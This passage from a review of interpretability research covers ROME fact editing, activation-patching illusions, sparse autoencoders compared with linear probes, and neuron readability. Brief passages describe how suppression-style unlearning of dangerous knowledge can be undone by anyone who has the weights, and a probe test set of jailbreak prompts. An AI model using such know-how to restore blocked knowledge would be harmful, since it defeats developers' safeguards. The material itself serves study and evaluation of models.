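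As expected, an oversized signal causes odd mistakes. In an example Nanda described, the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower in passing before a question about where Barack Obama was born, and the edited model answers "Rome". A model that had only learned a new location for the tower should not make this mistake.

The distinction matters in practice for *unlearning*, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Nanda thinks the field should be called "knowledge suppression" because its methods often add something that blocks the knowledge without erasing it. Anyone who can download the model and alter its parameters can usually remove the block. A developer who wants to release a model with no knowledge of biological weapons therefore needs to know whether that knowledge was erased or only blocked.

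### Whether location predicts where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Many facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor edit. The researchers then edited each fact at several layers.

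Tracing was almost useless as a guide to where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13 between trace strength and editing success. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

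Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with how well edits generalised, fact by fact, and found no relationship. Meng and colleagues had missed this because they compared averages over many facts, which showed tracing effects peaking in roughly the layers where edits generalised best.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested whether causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model, helps predict which layer is best to edit. Location might matter more for erasing a fact, or for strengthening one the model already knows, than for replacing it, so the paper tested those edits too, along with a version that used the same noisy input as tracing. Across four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. A second dataset, a second model and another way of locating facts led to the same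 conclusion. But all the facts were simple ones in short English prompts, and neither model had more than 6 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues still see some value in causal tracing. It helped show that MLP layers matter at the end of a subject's name, and ROME works better there than at other words. They think tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model, which need not be the best place to edit that fact. They suggest that a strong edit in one layer can override what the model gathers in several others, much as in Nanda's account.

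Researchers still use ROME as an editing method. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a language model with a different design, and Barez and colleagues still include location-based editing among the safety applications in their 2026 survey. But a successful edit is now weak evidence that the fact was stored where researchers made the edit.

### Patches that open an unused path

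In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a mechanism that could explain Hase and colleagues' result. They studied patches to a single direction in a layer's activations, a finer tool than replacing the entire layer. Using a network with three hidden neurons, they showed that patching a direction can change the answer as expected even when the model does not use that direction to store the relevant information.

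For an input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first neuron, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it equals x. Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

The input 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and the input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching information from the input 5 into the input 1, only along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally, changes the activations to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, which matches the output for the input 5, even though the patch did not change the third neuron, the one the network uses. The patch moved the difference between the inputs from the first neuron into the second, which is dormant for both inputs.

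Real models have many dimensions in which this could happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space cannot affect the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the sentences about Mary and John that Gao cites. GPT-2 small picks the right name partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers used an automatic search to find directions that seemed to carry this information, then patched in activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. In the table, 0% means the patch did not change the model's preference for the right name, 100% means it erased the preference, and anything higher means it reversed the preference.

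| What they patched | Reduction in the preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The entire MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer looked important by itself, but replacing the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also vanished when the researchers removed the part that cannot influence the output, as expected from the three-neuron example. The direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, kept nearly all its effect, and other experiments confirmed its role. Patching a direction can therefore give a correct result, but a change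 in the answer does not prove that the result is correct.

Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant path in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why ROME works in so many layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but still credit the work with advancing the field.

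The objection to the definition has some merit. Makelov and colleagues note that in the three-neuron network, whether a path counts as real or dormant depends on the axes chosen to describe the activations. Rotating the axes can make the "illusory" direction the real one. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. They also think it's implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a genuine copy of the message that happens to cancel itself out. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about how models are likely to work. The MLP layer figures are less open to dispute, and they show at least that the direction's effect was a poor guide to the layer's normal role.

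### Several explanations for one result

Nanda told Wiblin that ROME was good work, and used it to illustrate that "there's often multiple explanations that explain the same results" and that people easily become too confident in one. His point applies to all five cases. The observations were mostly sound and others could repeat them, but researchers accepted the first plausible explanation before testing it against a rival.

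The rival explanation was often ordinary. An outline of a bird can come from the photograph, and a shared theme can come from the choice of texts. Most of the decisive tests needed no new technology. Researchers could have randomised a network or checked a second collection of text when they first made their claims, but these tests came about a year after ROME and four years after Guided Backpropagation.

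People inside the field made all these corrections. Been Kim, who worked on the saliency tests and on Hase and colleagues' paper, had helped develop one of the saliency methods tested. One of the two researchers who wrote *Attention is not Explanation* had previously presented attention as a source of interpretability. Hase and colleagues thank two of ROME's creators for discussions. Potts, who defends the field against its sceptics, helped write the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

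These cases are well known because later tests found problems with them, so they cannot show how often published explanations fail. Explanations that passed a later test attract less attention, and many others have probably never been retested.

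## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the field's leading tool before many researchers had carefully compared them with simpler methods. When several groups made the comparison in early 2025, the simpler methods usually outperformed them, both at detecting a known concept and at steering a model towards one. SAEs have done better at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

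### How the method works

We can use the two neurons that represent three sports to show how an autoencoder takes activations apart and rebuilds them. Basketball is at (1, 0), baseball at (−0.5, 0.87) and tennis at (−0.5, −0.87). If a sentence mentions both basketball and baseball, the activations are the sum of the two, (0.5, 0.87).

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and store the activations x at one layer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 500 million words and word pieces.
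2. The encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one number for each feature. It multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). In the example, the basketball number is 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.87, or about 1. The baseball number is 1.15 × 0.87, also about 1. The tennis number comes out at −1 and becomes 0. Real autoencoders often have 32 times as many features as the layer has activations.
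3. Only a few features should be active at once. Some designs penalise active features during training. Others cap their number, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) do in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.
4. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the arrows of the active features: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Here (1, 0) plus (−0.5, 0.87) gives (0.5, 0.87), a perfect reconstruction.
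5. After training, an AI model reads the passages that most activate a feature and writes a short description. A second AI model uses the description to guess which of 100 other passages activate the feature. The share it gets right is the feature's interpretability score.

In the version with a penalty, training adjusts both matrices to make this loss as small as possible:

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

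The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activations, and λ sets the weight of that sum. With λ = 0.1, the example has a loss of 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. Using the basketball feature alone would lower the penalty by 0.1 but add an error of about 1, so training favours using both.

Sparse autoencoders appealed to researchers largely because they need only ordinary text, whereas a probe finds only a property that a researcher has thought of and labelled. Researchers also hoped autoencoders would offer a way around polysemantic neurons. The early results were good. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported higher interpretability scores for learned features than for the baselines, even on randomly chosen pieces of text. Researchers then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. But without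 a list of a model's true features, they had to judge autoencoders by indirect measures.

### Detecting a known concept

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported a practical test of how well autoencoder features could detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying) that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capitals.

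An ordinary linear probe, which uses every activation, scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do well on these prompts, because a probe that uses a few clean concepts should have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

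The autoencoders did worse partly because their reconstructions lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions instead of the real activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. Harmful intent may also be too vague an idea to build from a few features, and the team was no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won. The result is therefore better evidence about whether autoencoders are useful than about whether their features are real. It and other negative findings helped persuade the team to move most of its effort elsewhere.

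In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 tasks, so their results depend less on any one task. The probes had to recognise front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and basketball players, among other things. The researchers also made the tasks harder in four ways they thought would favour autoencoders: supplying few examples, making one answer rare, mislabelling some of the data, or changing the kind of text between training and testing.

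For two of these conditions, and for the ordinary one, they measured what a practitioner would gain from having autoencoder probes available. They ran the comparison once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without, each time picking the method that did best on validation data for each dataset and then scoring it on separate test data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score, which will produce some wins by luck. In ordinary conditions, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having these probes available slightly lowered average test performance. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful overall advantage in any of the four harder conditions either.

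A feature's label can be convincing but broader than what the feature detects. One feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it was closer to a feature for two English words than for the concept.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders on one dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved the baseline in an equivalent way, using a probe that learns which words to weigh most, and the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising results kept disappearing once the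 researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

Differences in baselines probably do not explain every disagreement in the literature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that some positive results on Gemma compare autoencoders only with probes on the last word. But the studies also differ in their data and classifiers, so nobody yet knows how much the choice of baseline contributes to their conflicting results.

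### Steering towards a known concept

Detection tests show only whether a feature goes with a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether features could put a concept into a model's answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. An AI judge gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

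The simplest internal method they tried was difference in means. It takes the average activation on text that contains the concept, subtracts the average on text that doesn't, and uses the result as the direction for that concept.

| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
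| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest that bad feature labels were a large part of the detection problem. When researchers used 144 labelled examples to choose a feature, they could usually find one that tracked the concept, but it did about as well as a classifier that just counts words (0.914). Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Prompting also has an advantage here, because developers train these models to follow prompts.

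Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, filtered out features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Their features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but not as well as prompting. Because they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each set of posts, the result shows that some features steer well, but not that a researcher who wants a particular concept will find a good feature for it. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" that is more useful in research than in products.

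### Random models and random autoencoders

High interpretability scores had been a main reason to trust the features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores in the same way that Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the randomized models' activations.

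In many settings, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word received fresh random numbers every time it appeared. This suggests that the features scored well because a random network still processes the same word in the same way each time, so its activations preserve much of the structure of the text. For example, an autoencoder can recover an easily described feature for the word "Tuesday" from such a network.

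However, features in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building more abstract concepts, while features in random models stayed simple. The gap in scores was also wider for small models. So autoencoders do pick up something that models learn in training, but the usual score does not measure it.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. In one version, they let each feature's direction turn by at most 37 degrees from its random starting point. This version scored close to a fully trained autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with one feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). However, the limit was fairly loose and left room for real learning. When they fixed the directions completely, reconstruction got much worse, but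 a single feature still detected concepts about as well as before, since a few of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs they tested explained 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. This is worrying because safety researchers are often looking for something rare. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests used to evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the whole method.

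### Features that split, absorb one another or change

The training loss helps explain why features can go wrong. It rewards short lists of active features but doesn't measure whether those features are meaningful. In the sports example, a fourth feature with the arrow (0.5, 0.87) could stand for "basketball and baseball together". It would reconstruct the sentence perfectly by itself, with a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.2. If the two sports often appeared together, the loss would favor learning this combination, even though the model represents them separately.

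*Absorption* has a similar cause. Suppose a model has one direction for "sport" and another at right angles to it for "basketball". A text about basketball activates both, and representing them with two separate features incurs a penalty of 0.2. An autoencoder can reduce the penalty to 0.14 by combining both directions into one basketball feature and leaving the sport feature off. The sport feature then responds to tennis and baseball but not to basketball. Someone who reads its top examples would label it "sport" and miss the exception, which could be serious if the feature were for deception instead.

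Features can also *split*. A larger dictionary may replace one basketball feature with separate ones for players, teams and scores, and no fact about the model determines which dictionary size is right. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies showing that features also depend heavily on the settings and on the random numbers that training starts from. Two autoencoders trained on the same data can therefore find different features in the same model. This can happen even when they perform well, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues. An unstable feature can still be useful for a particular task, but is hard to call a basic unit of the model's thinking.

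### What imperfect reconstructions cost

If an autoencoder captured everything that mattered in a layer, researchers could replace the real activations with its reconstructions and the model would work as before. In practice the model gets worse at predicting text. Papers often report the damage as *loss recovered*:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstructions − original loss) / (loss with the layer set to zero − original loss)

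Suppose the model's original loss is 2, reconstructions raise it to 3, and setting the whole layer to zero raises it to 13. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or 91%. The score is this high only because zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost anything looks good by comparison. A loss of 3 instead of 2 means the model typically gives the right next word less than 40% of the probability it did before.

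Lucius Bushnaq, who works on parameter decomposition, and Leo Gao preferred to measure the damage in training compute. They asked how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text equally badly. For a GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million features, it would take about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. Bushnaq guessed that most other autoencoders did worse. The 10% figure also comes from using reconstructions at only one layer, while a study of circuits needs them at several.

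The compute measure is better because a model gets harder to improve as it gets better. Lowering the loss from 2 to 1.5 takes far more training than lowering it from 5 to 4.5, so a small rise from a low loss can erase much of what the model learned. But researchers need a set of smaller models for comparison, and fitting a reliable curve to them is difficult. A tool that scores low on this measure can still be useful. Even a perfect score wouldn't make a tool informative, since a model's own neurons reproduce its activations exactly without explaining them. Bushnaq's later parameter decomposition did little better on a similar measure.

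Researchers have since reduced the loss by briefly training the autoencoder further on the model's predictions. They have also adjusted the language model to suit the autoencoder, but they are then studying a slightly different model.

### Where autoencoders still help

The best defence of autoencoders is that most of these comparisons gave the competing methods the concept to look for. Difference in means needs examples of the concept, so someone has to think of it first. While looking at which autoencoder features best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the autoencoder.

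Simpler methods can make discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million words and word pieces, saw that it responded most to punctuation, and reached the same conclusion. Earlier researchers had successfully used autoencoder features to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, but deleting the gendered words later proved to work well too.

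The remaining case for sparse autoencoders is partly convenience, because anyone can look up ready-made features and labels for some open models on the website Neuronpedia. A more basic advantage is that they can break a classifier's decision into several separate reasons, whereas a linear probe gives only one overall direction. In a well-known grammar dataset with many wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single autoencoder feature that classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately than an ordinary classifier did.

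Newer designs address some of the faults. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require the small ones to work by themselves, which discourages specific features from absorbing general ones. Smith and colleagues thought this had made substantial progress on absorption. By changing the penalty in another design, they also largely removed features that fire on a great many words and seem to mean nothing. For probing, though, Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement across eight designs released between 2023 and 2024.

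These claims of progress depend on unreliable benchmarks. Chanin (2026) audited the standard set in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that scores on two of its measures could get worse as an autoencoder trained for longer. Chanin then trained four similar Matryoshka designs three times each, from different random starting points. On nine of 34 measures, a different design scored best each time. The most reliable test of usefulness was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, but even that was poor at distinguishing similar designs.

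For now, researchers who know what to look for and have labelled examples should start with a linear probe, and those who want to change a model's answers should start with a prompt. An autoencoder is worth using when researchers don't yet know what to look for, as when they are investigating a strange behaviour or a suspicious dataset. They can then treat its features as hypotheses and test them in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Dallas prompt.

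Autoencoders also win on some narrow tasks. One early study found them better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled examples were scarce. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares ways of matching items across formal proof languages, which mathematicians use to write proofs that a computer can check. Autoencoder features beat both dense representations and plain text matching on all three pairs of languages, in one case by 0.30 and 0.17. On program code, they lost to text matching in all seven programming languages.

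## Do single neurons have readable meanings?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they thought most single neurons were unreadable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, argued that it was wrong. The dispute since then has conflated three questions: whether people can accurately describe what a neuron does, whether neurons are the right units for studying a network, and whether descriptions of neurons together explain the network's behaviour. Researchers now have fairly good evidence that they can describe many neurons, but much less evidence on the other two questions.

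### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Barez and colleagues recount that early researchers assumed some neurons each stood for a single concept, and developed methods for finding those neurons. The best-known counterexamples came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network had stored the car as an unusual combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. They published the circuit in 2020 as an example of superposition.

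In 2022 Anthropic's researchers trained toy networks that represented more features than they had neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, concludes from these networks that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations". Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that two results from 2023 then made the neurons of language models look hopeless to interpret. In an Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used AI to explain neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

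But a neuron can respond to unrelated things without any superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, cat = (0.71, 0.71) and car = (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron activates at 0.71 for both, so it looks polysemantic. There is no superposition, because there are as many neurons as features and the feature directions are at right angles. *Superposition Is Not “Just” Neuron Polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the other two, the network represents features nonlinearly or composes its representations without having separate features at all.

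Superposition among neurons would look different. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* includes a network that recognises famous names, such as Babe Ruth, and rejects mixtures, such as Babe Jordan. It works with six neurons:

1. Every first name sends a 1 to three of the neurons and a 0 to the others. The matching surname sends a 1 to the same three.
2. Each neuron adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. It therefore fires only if both names send it a 1.
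3. The network adds up the six neurons and subtracts 2.5. A positive result means "famous".

Babe Ruth activates three neurons and scores 0.5. Peyton Ruth activates only the two neurons that "Peyton" and "Ruth" have in common, and scores −0.5. Babe Jordan activates none and scores −2.5. Six neurons can recognise eight people this way, and 12 can recognise 64. Each neuron helps recognise half of the people, so its list of names would look arbitrary. But someone built this network by hand, so it shows only that such an arrangement is possible.

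### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues in his essay that the evidence from InceptionV1 was misread, starting with the neuron for cats and cars. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, and Nanda and Potts are among those who doubt it.

In 2019, researchers studied a neuron partly by having an algorithm generate an image that activated it as strongly as possible. The Chinese technology journalist 高允毅 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！* that, according to Cammarata, this went wrong because InceptionV1's training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked for whatever suppressed the neuron most. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, the front of a car and the spray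 from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

On this account, the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has symmetrical sides. The car signal passes through them to the parts of the network that recognise cars and those that recognise dogs. Cammarata found nothing that decodes the combination as a hidden car. He also knows of no other published circuit like it.

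Someone came up with the label "V shape" after seeing the examples, and such labels have misled researchers before. The suppression evidence makes this one more credible, because we wouldn't expect wheels to suppress a neuron that merely mixed cats with cars. Still, correcting two famous examples from an image model doesn't show that language models lack superposition.

Cammarata's retrained networks provide broader evidence. He kept InceptionV1's size and training data but added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

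高 describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a network packs unrelated things together when it runs out of space, those 10 neurons should have been jumbled. All 10 were readable, though broader, and one did the work of ten detectors for curves at different angles. But this early layer handles simple shapes, so it had plenty of related things to merge. A late layer, where the original confusion arose, would be a harder test.

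Anthropic's researchers had already found that changing a model's architecture can make its neurons more readable. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), they replaced a language model's activation function, and many more neurons then seemed to match recognisable concepts in blinded tests. But they also found some evidence that the new design made certain features clearer by hiding others. Counting readable neurons can't show whether this happened in Cammarata's networks, because the count would miss a feature spread thinly over many readable neurons.

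Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* to explain why neurons still respond to several things. The idea is that during training, a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, and then to something related to that. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 高's example, a neuron for rapeseed flowers could come to respond to yellow objects, dogs in fields and broccoli through several such chains.

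A chain like this could connect almost any two things after the fact. The order in which the branches appear is better evidence, because each should develop after the one it grew from. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and reports that the pattern holds wherever he has looked. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers could predict a neuron's next branch, or show that they can't tell equally good stories about random directions in activation space.

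### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's best-known number concerns neuron *poles*. In many current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and combines them:

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to almost nothing, so g acts as a gate for u. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. A neuron can be positive for one kind of input and negative for another, so Cammarata counts the positive and negative poles separately.

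In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, his team estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

The share depends heavily on how many weak activations the team counts. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. Someone who counted those weaker activations might assign the neuron several meanings instead of one. The share also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing, and on which layers the team samples. In small samples where his team looked more closely at strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. He included a single score only because early readers felt lost without one.

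For the same reason, the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress. The two figures come from different models and different tests, and "one main job, often with related offshoots" is a generous standard. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) finds that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept are consistently polysemantic, which seems to contradict the 90% figure. But it also reports that the concepts a neuron responds to mostly occupy separate ranges of activation strength. The same neuron could therefore fail a test that includes all its activations and pass one restricted to the strongest.

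### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more careful study published by Goodfire in November, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides the neurons in its MLP layers into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each word.

The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each word, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for example, it would have risen to 2.06, and the model would typically have given the right next word about 6% less probability. Removing all the weak activations that make a neuron look confusing therefore has little effect on most predictions.

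Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into *modes* by these connections, treating the similarity of the texts as secondary. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron that responds to Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that a short description covers a neuron's important activations.

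AI agents wrote these descriptions after experimenting on the neurons, and the researchers tested them in three ways:

1. An AI judge read a description and decided whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. A model used the description to predict a neuron's strong activations word by word. Putting the predictions in place of the real values recovered 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
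3. A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces.

The 95% figure is the least informative, because a description as loose as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random text even if the neuron did not respond to any other ship. Writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than any earlier example is harder, because the description has to work on text the agents had not seen. The 73% figure covers only strong activations, where the neurons are easiest to describe.

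These scores also need a comparison with scores for directions that aren't neurons. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. Tigges and colleagues rightly include random directions as baselines when they analyze what neurons do in circuits. High accuracy against random text shows that neurons are readable but not that they are special, since agents might describe many other directions just as well.

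### What a neuron adds to the answer

A list of texts that activate a neuron leaves out the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. The neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study done on Anthropic's fellowship programme, used the Jacobian lens to translate these contributions into words.

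One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and both times the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An earlier automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. Cammarata's team made a similar mistake with the Titanic neuron. Its seemingly unrelated jobs often turned out to be predicting "boat" as the next word. The team's tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

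Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This weakens the case for superposition, though it doesn't rule out neurons that add different concepts on different occasions. The lens could also miss a contribution that no single word expresses. And "John" accurately describes what one neuron adds, but it covers both an evangelist and a password cracker, which have little else in common, so the neuron seems to represent a word rather than a person.

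### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's figure of 320 neurons came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each word. The table covers the four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers.

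| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per word | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In each family, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose, to 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would take more than three days to read how the model processed one word.

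The group also found that Goodfire's model looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and counting its neurons raises the share kept from about 8% to 18%. If researchers instead rank all the neurons together, they need to keep 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

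The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends one expert mostly words about geography, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in geography. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same words with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the word is. It also plans to label neurons itself to test the 90% figure.

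### Where superposition might be

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition occurs in a language model's residual stream but not in its neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

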